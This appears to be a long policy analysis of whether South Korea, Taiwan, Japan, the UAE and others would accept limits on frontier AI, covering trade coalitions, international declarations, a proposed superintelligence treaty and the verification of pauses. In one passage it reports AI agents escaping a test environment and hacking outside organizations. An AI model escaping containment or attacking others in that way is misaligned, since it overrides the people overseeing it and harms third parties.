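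The UAE has produced good AI models, but none at the frontier. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body, briefly topped a ranking of open models with Falcon in 2023. K2 Think, which a state university and G42 released in September 2025, was cheap to develop partly because its developers started with an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The UAE wants to lead the world in AI by 2031, but in practice it has given up much of its hope of technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American systems. It made a similar trade in 2009, when it agreed not to enrich uranium in return for American nuclear cooperation.

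A theory of coalitions is harder to apply in the UAE because the same few people direct the state and the investments. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser. No independent finance ministry is likely to resist the programme, and most of the workers whom AI might replace are foreigners who cannot vote. Rulers who want the country to have an income after oil can treat AI as another industry for a trading hub, alongside ports and airlines.

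### Whether the bomb's opponents now profit from AI

The growth objection seems strongest in these countries because the interests that benefited from nuclear restraint now earn money from the AI race. But this is wrong as a claim about particular companies. TSMC was founded in 1987, the year before American officials made Taiwan shut its research reactor, and South Korea exported more clothing than chips in the 1970s. There is also no good evidence that exporters in either country lobbied against the bomb, though Solingen's theory doesn't require that they did.

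The claim is stronger as one about kinds of interest, but "the race" can mean either Americans building frontier models or a company's own government building one. A company may profit from the first and gain nothing from the second.

| Economic interest | Nuclear weapons programme | Frontier race abroad | Frontier model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and memory makers | Risk to markets and capital | Very large gain | Little effect |
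| Cloud, telecom and AI companies | Little direct stake | Stronger rivals, but better models to resell | Gain from public chips and contracts |
| Large banks | Risk to foreign credit | Gain from lending and from using AI | Gain mainly as users |
| Other exporters | Risk to markets | Gain as users; higher prices for memory | Gain only if it suits their needs better |
| Finance ministry | Higher spending | More tax, if the country makes chips | Higher spending |

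The nuclear weapons entries follow Solingen's theory, and the AI entries are judgements based on the evidence above. The gains in the middle column explain why these states would dislike a general limit on AI, but they give these states no reason to race for frontier AI themselves. Taiwan, the most chip-dependent of the four, has only a tiny programme for a national model. South Korea has a large programme because its government worries about falling behind and its companies hope to share the subsidy.

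This means the growth objection holds for one kind of restraint but not another. It also means that D, the domestic cost of a programme, may be positive after all, even where AI is popular. A South Korean finance minister could welcome the chip boom and still consider a 4.7 trillion won model poor value.

### Interests that might prefer limits

Chipmakers have their own reasons to fear a race that goes too fast. Memory companies tend to expand when prices are high, then lose money when the new factories open. SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023. In November 2026 Lu Cheng-tao, an economist at President Capital Management in Taipei, saw no major problem in current orders but thought buying by American customers could very well change in the first half of 2027.

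Suppliers can protect themselves against a fall in demand without a treaty. Taiwan's statistics agency says large customers have reserved future production through multi-year supply agreements, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán prevé un crecimiento del PIB del 13,28 % en 2026* (2026). Suppliers can also build factories more slowly. A legal ceiling on frontier development might prevent some overbuilding, but only by causing the kind of fall in demand that suppliers fear. In The Straits Times' *South Korea November exports double to record on chip boom*, Park Sang-hyun of iM Securities names two things that could badly shake chip exports: a sharp slowdown in AI investment and data-centre construction, and a worse conflict between the United States and China over technology.

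Companies and households outside the chip industry have more reason to favor slowing the AI race. Scarcity has raised the price of memory, which makers of phones, cars and ordinary computers also need. The Bank of Korea raised its interest rate to 3.25% in November partly because of inflation, so indebted households are paying more interest as a result of a boom from which many have gained little. South Korean consumption grew 2.6% in the first half of 2026 while the economy grew 3.8%, as The Korea Times' *Strong chip exports expected to spill over into private consumption* (2026) reports. The Bank of Korea expects the gains to spread through bonuses, dividends, government transfers and a stronger won, though a stronger won would hurt carmakers that export.

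Taiwan has a similar divide. The Taiwan Institute of Economic Research found that the gains were concentrated among AI-related suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026). Taiwan's state energy companies have been absorbing much of the rise in fuel costs, and their losses may force the government to choose between larger subsidies and higher prices. South Korea's government is also using public money to remove physical limits on the boom. Its 2027 budget proposal had 2.1 trillion won for power, water and industrial sites so that shortages wouldn't delay companies' investments.

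These complaints are about who gets the proceeds and who pays the electricity bill. Transfers, cheaper credit or a tariff on large power users could satisfy the people who make them. A limit on training runs in California would be a roundabout way to help a builder in Busan, and it would reduce the tax revenue that could help him directly.

Workers who expect AI to replace them have a more direct interest in limits. In January 2026 Hyundai Motor's union said it wouldn't accept a single humanoid robot in the factories without an agreement with management. Hyundai is one of South Korea's major exporters, and opposition like this could spread to office workers as the models improve. So far the union wants to control how employers use AI. It would object equally to a robot that ran on a three-year-old model, so a limit on new frontier models alone would do little to address its complaint.

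### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has also regulated AI while promoting it, which might suggest a coalition willing to accept limits. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The law directs the government to support research, training data and data centres. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. They must also manage risks and provide human oversight when they use AI in "high-impact" areas such as healthcare, hiring and loan decisions.

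South Korea requires developers of the largest models to identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and to have a system for responding to accidents. The government set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, about five times the estimate for GPT-4. On the cautious assumption above, the frontier project's 10,000 chips would reach that threshold in about ten weeks. The government could therefore soon be applying the rule to a company in which the state is a large shareholder.

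The penalties are light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $23,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The Act does not limit the size of the models companies can train. Foreign companies with enough business in South Korea have to appoint a local representative, so the rules do not burden only domestic firms.

The Act shows that chip exporters, telecom companies and the government can tolerate an official who measures training compute and asks about risks. But the other half of the law promised these groups support, and the law cost them almost no sales, so their consent to reporting is very weak evidence of whether they would consent to a cap.

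### Which kinds of restraint each coalition could accept

Taiwan is hardly racing for frontier AI now, so its coalition could promise to stay out without giving up anything it values. It can also accept limits on supplying China, since it put Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC on its own export-control list in June 2025. Refusing American customers would be much harder, because they are the source of the boom and their government protects Taiwan. A general limit on supply would be harder for Taiwan than for the other three states.

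South Korea could more easily give up its frontier project than its chip sales. The project's strongest supporters are a ministry and a group of technology companies whose contribution isn't settled. If the 11 trillion won in private funding doesn't arrive, the country may end up forgoing the race without having decided to. A credible promise of access to American models would make giving up the project easier to defend. Restricting chip supplies to China would cost South Korea more than Taiwan. China bought $30.6 billion of South Korean goods of all kinds in November, compared with $26.2 billion for the United States. The memory shortage reduces that cost for now, but a government making a lasting promise has to consider the next glut.

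A Bank of Korea estimate gives some idea of how much output South Korea would lose under a general limit. In the bank's pessimistic case, AI services are slow to make money, the United States builds fewer data centres and memory prices fall. Growth would then be 0.7 percentage points lower in 2027 and 0.9 points lower in 2028, according to HeadTopics' *한은, 내년 성장률 4.1% 상향 전망...반도체 호황과 AI 투자 견인*. Output would end up about 1.6% below the main forecast. In the earlier example of a state whose output is 1,000, that is a loss of 16, compared with 9 for the state that only used AI.

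The South Korean economy would still grow by 3.4% in 2027 in this case, so a ruling coalition could probably survive it. A ceiling on training might also do less damage than the slump the Bank imagined. Taiwan's statistics agency says agents and inference (the running of finished models) are driving demand for computing, and a training limit would leave both legal. But investors might read a treaty as the end of the boom and sell at once. South Korea's coalition could perhaps accept a ceiling that started well above current models and tightened slowly, but it would resist one that stopped the next generation.

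Of the four, Japan could most easily agree to limit frontier AI, though one company, SoftBank, would object strongly. Japan could forgo building a general-purpose frontier model with the finance ministry's approval, and it already restricts exports of chipmaking tools to China. Because chips and chipmaking machines are only about a tenth of its exports, a general limit would hurt Japan mainly as a user of AI, since its hospitals and factories would miss out on improvements. An ageing country would feel that loss, but Japan would avoid the sudden fall in exports and tax revenue that South Korea and Taiwan would face.

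The UAE could agree not to develop frontier AI in return for access to it, much as it agreed to forgo uranium enrichment. To restrict supply, it would have to withhold money and sites, giving up the new industry it is paying to create. A general limit on AI development would reduce the value of its data centres if they stood idle, though its shares in existing developers might hold up better because the limit could make it harder for new competitors to overtake them. Abu Dhabi's rulers could change course faster than any of the other three governments because they have so few domestic partners to persuade, but they could also reverse the decision more easily.

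## What integrated states have promised on frontier AI

Between September and November 2026, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, Singapore, the UAE and Canada each signed at least one international statement on frontier AI. These statements are more direct evidence of what governments will accept than their chipmakers' interests are, although a government gives up far less by signing one than by losing an export market. Between them, the governments promised to support safety testing, share incident reports and protect supply chains, but none promised to stay out of the race for frontier AI.

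### The call for control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The Dutch government published it the next day, so some reports give the later date. In the version on the Finnish president's website, the signatories make three requests:

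1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region can get trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

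The signatories mention warnings that AI could develop faster than people can manage its risks, but they don't ask anyone to slow down or stop. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* also notes this, and reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had called for slower development earlier that month.

The mandatory testing that the leaders requested could still delay a release, but they addressed the request to companies and didn't say who would require the testing or what should happen to a model that failed. The statement isn't binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds.

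Testing before release also wouldn't have prevented the kind of incident that worried the leaders. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also hacked other organizations during tests. Rules on how companies contain models during development might have helped more.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is useful, but it doesn't imply a limit on AI development. The IAEA checks that governments don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and it has never limited how many power reactors a country can build. It also began work in 1957, eleven years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so an inspection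 body can exist before there is a general agreement to enforce.

### Who signed and who stayed out

Reports of the number of signatories differ. The Finnish list of 21 September has 22 names. One is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and the other 21 come from 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The next day, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, since the statement is open to new signatories, or Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice.

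Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UAE signed. The United States, China, France, Britain, Japan, India and South Korea didn't. Taiwan isn't a UN member, so we can infer very little from its absence.

Outside the United States and China, only South Korea, Canada, France and Britain had a notable model in Stanford HAI's count for 2025, and of these only Canada signed. The other three may have stayed away to protect their AI developers, but France and Britain had diplomatic plans of their own, and a government can miss a signing for reasons unrelated to AI. Sweden, the only Nordic country missing from the first list, had held a general election eight days earlier.

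France had been asking for both regulation and access. At the G7 summit in June, days after Washington cut off foreign users of Fable 5, President Emmanuel Macron urged the United States not to keep its best AI to itself. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that leaders there discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use restricted American models. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026) reports that Macron also said France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

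In September he called for an international organization to reduce the risk that a few companies or countries would control the most powerful models, according to the Bulgarian news site Taralej. A government that worries about this can support strict rules and still want more countries to build frontier AI.

On 9 November, Macron brought governments and seven AI companies together to launch the Paris Call for AI safety and security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the main promises:

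- Developers will disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate their models, and have a way to shut them down.
- Governments will set up secure channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.
- Governments and developers will work towards a common way to assess risks and will put non-sensitive test results in a public repository.

Mistral signed the declaration, so France's main contender was apparently willing to accept its terms. They're easy to accept because, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, also describes responsible AI development and adoption as "unprecedented drivers of economic, scientific, and social progress." Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor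 at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the contents but told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that such promises would never work without regulators to follow them up.

Japan was among the first governments to endorse the Paris Call, according to Global News. After the meeting, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi supported more technical exchanges on assessing risks, but she stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Her position is consistent with wanting to know what the models can do without accepting common limits on them.

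South Korea and India signed the San Francisco Declaration, the American-led pledge on AI supply chains, but not the September call. South Korea may not oppose the call's requests, since its AI Basic Act already requires developers of the largest models to manage their risks.

### Britain's offer to broker an agreement

Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised in his speech to the UN General Assembly that Britain would lead negotiations on a global AI agreement, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to pursue the agreement. At home, his government was considering a legal duty to report serious AI incidents.

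The G20's one clear advantage over the September call is that the United States and China are both members. Its other members include five countries that signed the call (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye), as well as France, Japan, India and South Korea.

The G20 also has serious disadvantages. Its declarations aren't legally binding, and because it works by consensus, either leading power could remove anything it disliked. Two of the countries that matter most for supply restraint, the Netherlands and Taiwan, aren't members in their own right. Britain also signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, which may make it look less neutral to Beijing.

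Burnham's aims seem closer to common standards than to a ceiling. After the November meeting, his government talked about the risks of AI alongside its potential in treating cancer and dementia. It also offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. A broker may need to be vague at this stage, since demanding a ceiling might drive away both leading powers before talks began. But we can't yet count the offer as support for a general limit.

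### Signing both declarations

Australia, Singapore and the UAE signed both the September call and the San Francisco Declaration. The two statements differ in who leads them and what they are meant to prevent:

| | Call for Control | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September 2026 | 15 November 2026 |
| First signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission | The United States and nine partners |
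| Main worry | AI that escapes human control | Theft, smuggling and economic coercion |
| Next step | Explore an international institution | Set up working groups |
| Limit on building AI | None | None |

One explanation is that the three countries are hedging. They want American chips now and a say in any global institution that might later set the rules. The UAE has an especially strong reason to hedge, because so much of its AI industry depends on the US government's permission.

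But hedging usually means choosing two things that conflict, and these statements don't yet conflict. A country that mainly wants to use AI would want both safe models and a steady supply of chips. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave roughly this reason for signing the September call. He wanted Singapore to benefit from AI and thought safeguards would require international cooperation because the risks cross borders.

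Norway has similar aims. In May, four months before Støre launched the call, its government announced that Norway had joined Pax Silica, the American-led group behind the San Francisco Declaration. The trade minister, Cecilie Myrseth, said in *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* that membership would help Norway create value and improve its security.

Consistent aims seem the best explanation, but it is hard to be sure because the three countries that signed both gave up little by signing. None of them had a notable model in Stanford's 2025 count, so mandatory testing would fall mainly on foreign developers. The San Francisco Declaration also doesn't require them to give up any customer that American export rules didn't already cover.

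If governments created the proposed institution, its inspectors might need to know where large clusters of chips are and how developers train their models. Signatories of the San Francisco Declaration are supposed to keep such information from hostile actors; Tulsa Today's copy of the declaration includes "knowledge" among sensitive technologies. If China joined the institution and sent inspectors, Singapore might have to choose between verification and secrecy, and we would learn much more from its choice than from either signature.

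### The European Union's binding rules

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, thinks the September signatories overlooked powers they already had. He warned in the cash.ch article *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiating a global agreement would take years, while the EU could enforce its existing law now.

That law is the AI Act, the strongest example of an integrated economy regulating frontier AI. It covers general-purpose models offered on the European market, wherever the developer trained them. The strictest rules apply to models the law presumes to carry "systemic risk", including any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about half of GPT-4's estimated training compute. Their developers must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

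These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk or, if necessary, withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $65 billion, the maximum would be nearly $2 billion, compared with about $23,000 under South Korea's law.

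When von der Leyen signed the September call, she was asking the world to adopt much of what European law already required. The EU's promise is more credible than Australia's because a developer that ignores it can lose money.

The Act still doesn't set a general limit on AI development. A developer can train a model of any size if it meets the duties, and the law exempts models used only for research before release, as well as AI for military and national security purposes. If the Commission removed a model from the EU market, the developer could keep improving it and sell it elsewhere. European companies would lose access, much as they did when Washington suspended Fable 5. Removing a model would therefore hurt the EU too, especially if its hospitals and factories depended on it.

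The politics of the Act fit the coalition theory fairly well. While the EU was negotiating it in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for the underlying models with codes of conduct. France had Mistral to protect and Germany had Aleph Alpha, which then hoped to compete with the American companies. The three governments failed to remove the rules, but even governments that supported AI regulation in general had resisted it when it threatened a local developer.

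The EU has also postponed the law's "high-risk" rules, which cover AI that companies use in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. Under changes that took effect in July 2026, most of these rules will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission proposed the changes as part of a programme to cut red tape and make European companies more competitive.

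The duties the EU kept on schedule fall mostly on American developers, while those it postponed also fall on European banks, employers and manufacturers. An internationalizing coalition would probably prefer this arrangement. The EU postponed these duties partly because the technical standards for showing compliance weren't ready. But the emphasis on competitiveness suggests that the EU would find a costly limit on its own industry much harder to accept than rules for foreign industry.

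### What the signatures show

Most of these commitments don't belong to any of the three kinds of restraint:

| Commitment | Abstention | Supply restraint | General limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | None | None | None, though crossing a threshold could lead to a meeting |
| Paris Call | None | None | None, though developers must be able to shut models down |
| San Francisco Declaration | None | Against theft, smuggling and hostile actors | None |
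| EU AI Act | None | None | None, though the EU can remove a model from its market |
| British G20 offer | None | None | Undecided |

A signature is evidence of a government's plans only if governments with other plans would be less likely to sign. Suppose half of governments intend to abstain from frontier AI and the other half intend to build it if they can. If 90% of the abstainers and 80% of the builders would sign the September call, about 53% of signatories would be abstainers, barely more than the 50% among all governments. Now suppose signing meant opening data centres to foreign inspectors, and 90% of the abstainers but only 20% of the builders would agree. About 82% of signatories would then be abstainers. These numbers are invented, but the September call is clearly closer to the first case.

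In 1990, NPT membership was also a misleading guide to whether Iraq, Libya, Argentina and Brazil were seeking nuclear weapons. Iraq and Libya had ratified the treaty but worked on weapons anyway, and Iraq hid much of its programme from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War. Argentina and Brazil renounced nuclear weapons years before they joined.

Several signatories are spending money on AI development, which is harder to fake than a public statement. Between signing the September call and the Paris Call, Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Canadian developer. "We're building it right here in the right way," Prime Minister Mark Carney told reporters. In March, Canadian and Norwegian ministers had agreed to explore working together on frontier models with safety as a basic design principle, according to the Norwegian Government's *Canada Norway joint statement on AI*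 (2026). Both governments' actions are consistent with the September call, because its signatories asked developers to be careful but did not ask for fewer developers.

The calls could still matter if they lead to the kind of international rules that Solingen's theory assumes. The NPT grew out of a campaign by Ireland, a small country with no nuclear programme, which first proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958. The General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution in 1961, but the treaty opened for signature only in 1968, after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a draft. Ireland has also signed the September call, but neither leading AI power has.

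## Whether trade could hold together a coalition for limits on AI

Governments that signed the September call for control of frontier AI gave up very little, and those that didn't sign lost nothing. Economically integrated states could change this by making trade conditional on accepting limits. In the nuclear cases, a government's dependence on trade restrained it mainly when the United States used that dependence as leverage. A coalition of second-tier states would have to create such leverage itself and use it on the United States and China.

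### How a club makes joining pay

The best-developed version of the idea comes from climate policy. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, starts from free-riding. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but gets only a small share of the benefit. If ten equal countries act alone, each sets a carbon price at a tenth of the level best for all of them together. An agreement without penalties hardly helps. As more countries join, the agreed price rises further above what any one of them would choose alone, so each gains more by leaving. In his simple model, only coalitions of two or three countries last.

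Nordhaus's solution is a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside it. He calculates that a 2% tariff would cost the United States about $10 billion a year, in 2011 prices, if it were the only country to stay out. Fairly low tariffs would bring in most countries if the agreed carbon price was at most $50 a ton.

The penalty also has to cost the members little. Most sanctions hurt both sides, which makes governments reluctant to use them. A small tariff, however, can benefit the country that imposes it, because foreign sellers bear part of the cost and the importing government keeps the revenue. Members would therefore have a reason to impose it. Nordhaus would amend international trade law to allow these tariffs and forbid retaliation against them.

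The nearest working example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members stopped importing the chemicals from non-members and later stopped exporting the chemicals to them. They also refused non-members' refrigerators and other products that contained the chemicals. A country outside the treaty could escape the bans by showing that it met the same limits. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to accept the limits alone. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, apparently in large part because it feared losing those markets. Taiwan couldn't join because of its diplomatic position, but it adopted the limits anyway.

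Two of the economies Solingen studied responded to a threat against their exports. The trade bans worked on smaller economies that might have stayed out, but nobody had to use them against the leading power, the United States. It was one of the largest producers of these chemicals and wanted the treaty, and its leading manufacturer, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes.

A penalty as small as Nordhaus's also wouldn't be enough for AI. His $10 billion penalty was about 0.06% of American output in 2011. In the earlier example, a general limit cost a state that only used AI about 0.9% of its output, some 14 times as much, and the United States would also lose some of its developers' profits. A much higher tariff would reduce trade and raise prices in the member countries, so its costs to them might exceed its benefits. The $10 billion figure also assumes that every other region, including China,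 has joined.

### A treaty that second-tier states could start

One proposed treaty would apply similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Its drafters think second-tier states are in a bad position whoever wins the race. They can't compete seriously, and if they ally with a superpower, they can only hope that it avoids a catastrophe and respects their sovereignty afterwards. The plan works like this:

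1. Members accept limits on their own AI research, with inspections. They could take the details from another agreement, such as the American–Chinese one described below.
2. The treaty takes effect only when its members have at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population.
3. Members then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of outsiders' AI services.
4. If an outsider's research crosses an agreed line, all members raise the penalties together, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
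5. As more countries join, staying out costs more. Eventually one superpower might join to weaken the other, and the last holdout would face everyone else.

In extreme cases, members could also claim a right of self-defence by arguing that the most dangerous research amounts to an armed attack.

The thresholds in the second step work like Montreal's ratification rule. They let governments show each other that they're willing to act, without provoking Washington while the club is still weak. But the population threshold is hard to meet. The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan together produce more than a quarter of world output but have less than a tenth of the world's people. They would need India, or several countries as large as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, which have much less to withhold from the AI supply chain.

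The waiting period also gives the leading powers advance warning. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that states that expect a ban may stockpile chips before it starts. The United States and China could buy as many chips as they can get while the membership approaches 20%.

### If the United States and China start the club

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) begins with the two leading powers instead. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction.

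Their draft would set a strict general limit, banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimated number used to train GPT-4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Governments would also restrict research that made general AI more capable, because better algorithms could otherwise make up for the smaller training runs. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

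The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and might add states with particular leverage over AI development. Other governments that joined could get security and access to computing, while those that refused might face sanctions. MIRI later explained that outsiders would also lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and couldn't sell AI services to members.

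This offer would probably attract most second-tier states. In the earlier example, a state that rents AI expects to gain 27 a year, and a general limit would reduce that to 18. If the state stayed out, it could keep running open-weight models it had already downloaded. But it couldn't replace its chips as they broke down or became obsolete, so its gain would eventually fall below 18.

Chip exporters would have even less reason to stay out of the coalition. If Washington accepted the limit, American customers would cut their orders whether or not South Korea joined, so joining would do little further damage to South Korean exports. If South Korea and its partners started a coalition without Washington, they would cause that damage themselves.

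Neither leading power wants this agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that it would end the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would still agree, since even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade them. They also suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures while political support grows. Under this plan, however, trade can help spread restraint only after both powers want it.

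### Selling only to markets where models pass a test

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose a less demanding plan in a commentary summarized in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would make access to their combined markets conditional on safety requirements, including mandatory testing before release and independent audits. They would also share testing facilities and agree on red lines for frontier development in time for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027.

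Requiring developers to test their models before selling them in the coalition's market would extend something like the EU's AI Act to a much larger market. A developer would comply if the tests cost less than losing those customers, which seems likely for most tests. Chip exporters would lose few sales, because developers would keep training and running models.

For the same reason, the plan might not slow the race much. A company could train a model of any size, use it internally and sell it in the United States while it waited for approval elsewhere. The red lines could penalize dangerous development by denying market access, but only if the members were willing to refuse the best models.

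With that refusal, each state would lose at most 6 a year out of a total gain of 30 in the earlier example, because closed models were worth at most that much more than open-weight ones. A government could perhaps accept that loss for a while, but it would then rely on open-weight models that mostly come from China.

### What members would lose

Refusing to sell chips would cost the coalition's members more than closing their markets. South Korea's memory makers would have almost no other buyers if their government blocked sales to their few large American customers. The Bank of Korea's pessimistic forecast would probably understate the damage, because it is for a scenario in which American companies are still buying.

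This fails Nordhaus's requirement that members can exclude outsiders at little cost to themselves. Climate policy has a similar problem with energy exporters. Bourany (2024) notes that carbon taxes change what fossil-fuel exporters and importers earn, which adds to the incentive to free-ride. Limits on AI would put chip exporters in much the same position as oil exporters.

A coalition could compensate members that lose by joining, but Nordhaus warns that dividing the gains can make it unstable. In his example, three countries agree to split a surplus of 300 equally. Two of them can then agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and the original agreement collapses. Taiwan or South Korea would have good reason to worry about this, since its customers might find other suppliers while the other members renegotiated its compensation.

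The second-tier treaty partly addresses this with its activation threshold, which protects members from large costs while the club is too small to achieve anything. MIRI also argues that a ban on outsiders' AI services would protect members' own companies from competitors that save money by ignoring safety rules. Some domestic companies would therefore gain from the import ban, which makes it a little more like Nordhaus's tariff, but it wouldn't help a memory maker that has lost its main customers.

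### Retaliation and replacement

Nordhaus wanted a legal ban on retaliation, but the United States might not respect one if the club were aimed at it. The second-tier treaty relies instead on its members acting together, so that the United States would have to punish all of them at once.

Washington could still offer individual members a better deal if they left, much as it negotiated separately with Japan and South Korea over tariffs in 2025. One of the treaty's supporters concedes that separate deals are a serious problem. He suggests very heavy penalties for members that defect, and says the club would need governments that deeply believe superintelligence is dangerous. If so, members would stay mainly because they feared superintelligence, and much less because of trade.

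The penalties might also come too late. A leader who thought superintelligence was only a few years away might accept enormous economic losses to get it first. Forethought gives the example of a future in which the United States produces 99% of world GDP. A tariff would be unlikely to deter a president who believed that was possible. The treaty's supporters reply that economic measures could slow the leading programmes and give members time to prepare military deterrence. But such deterrence would mean threatening two nuclear powers, one of which protects many of the likely members.

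Another risk is that the United States and China would replace their suppliers. MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for an outside country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that a coalition without the two leaders could stop them from producing it. The United States already has chip designers, a memory maker and a TSMC factory in Arizona. China is trying to copy every stage of the supply chain, although MIRI says progress is slow. A credible threat to withhold supplies would give both governments a reason to spend more on substitutes, even if ASML's machines took them a very long time to replace.

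### Checking that everyone complies

A penalty for breaking the limit is only useful if members can tell who has broken it. Under the American–Chinese agreement, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to chips, and member governments would interview AI researchers. A second-tier club couldn't send inspectors into a Texas data centre without American consent.

The coalition's members would know roughly how many new chips their companies had made, but not whether an American customer was using them to train a model. Barnett thinks satellite images, electricity supplies and supply-chain records could partly replace inspections of sensitive sites. These would help find large data centres but would be much less useful for telling training from ordinary use.

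Better algorithms also make a compute limit less effective over time. Estimates in Barnett suggest that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in about two years at the slower rate, or in about seven months at the faster one. Chokepoints in chip production would matter less and less unless governments also restricted research, which they can't do through export controls.

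### Why time to respond runs out

Even a pause with inspections might not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that both stop improving their AI. Either could resume in secret, so the other has to find out early enough to respond.

In his example, the weaker country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Companies keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that cheats later has more compute to cheat with. Catching up would take 8.6 months if the country started cheating after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two.

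Let m be the rate at which inspections produce findings each month, and w the number of months in which a finding would still be useful. Each country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1 and an unanswered secret advance at 3.2. A country that is caught in time ends up in the open race, so cheating doesn't pay if

m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1)] ≈ 0.38

Inspections reduce each country's payoff by 27m. Neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most about 0.056. The agreement therefore needs a window of at least 6.9 months, and in the example the window becomes too short after 18.9 months. If inspections reduced payoffs by half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if they reduced them by twice as much, it couldn't start.

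Gan's values are illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to the cost of pausing. He assumes pausing costs 0.2 and development costs 0.8, so each country saves 0.6 by pausing. He doesn't calculate how much growth a country would give up by pausing. Suppose lost growth raised the cost of pausing to 0.5, which is still less than the cost of development. Cooperation would then be worth 2.2, and the countries would need a window of about 13.6 months. They have only 12 months at the start, so they would never reach an agreement.

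A limit on training would hurt chip exporters less if customers kept buying chips to run finished models, but those purchases would give a cheating country more compute. In Gan's model, the agreement would last only 10.9 months if compute doubled every three months instead of every six. To make a pause last, governments might therefore have to limit chip sales too, and exporters would lose some of the business that made a training limit tolerable.

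### Getting out of the agreement

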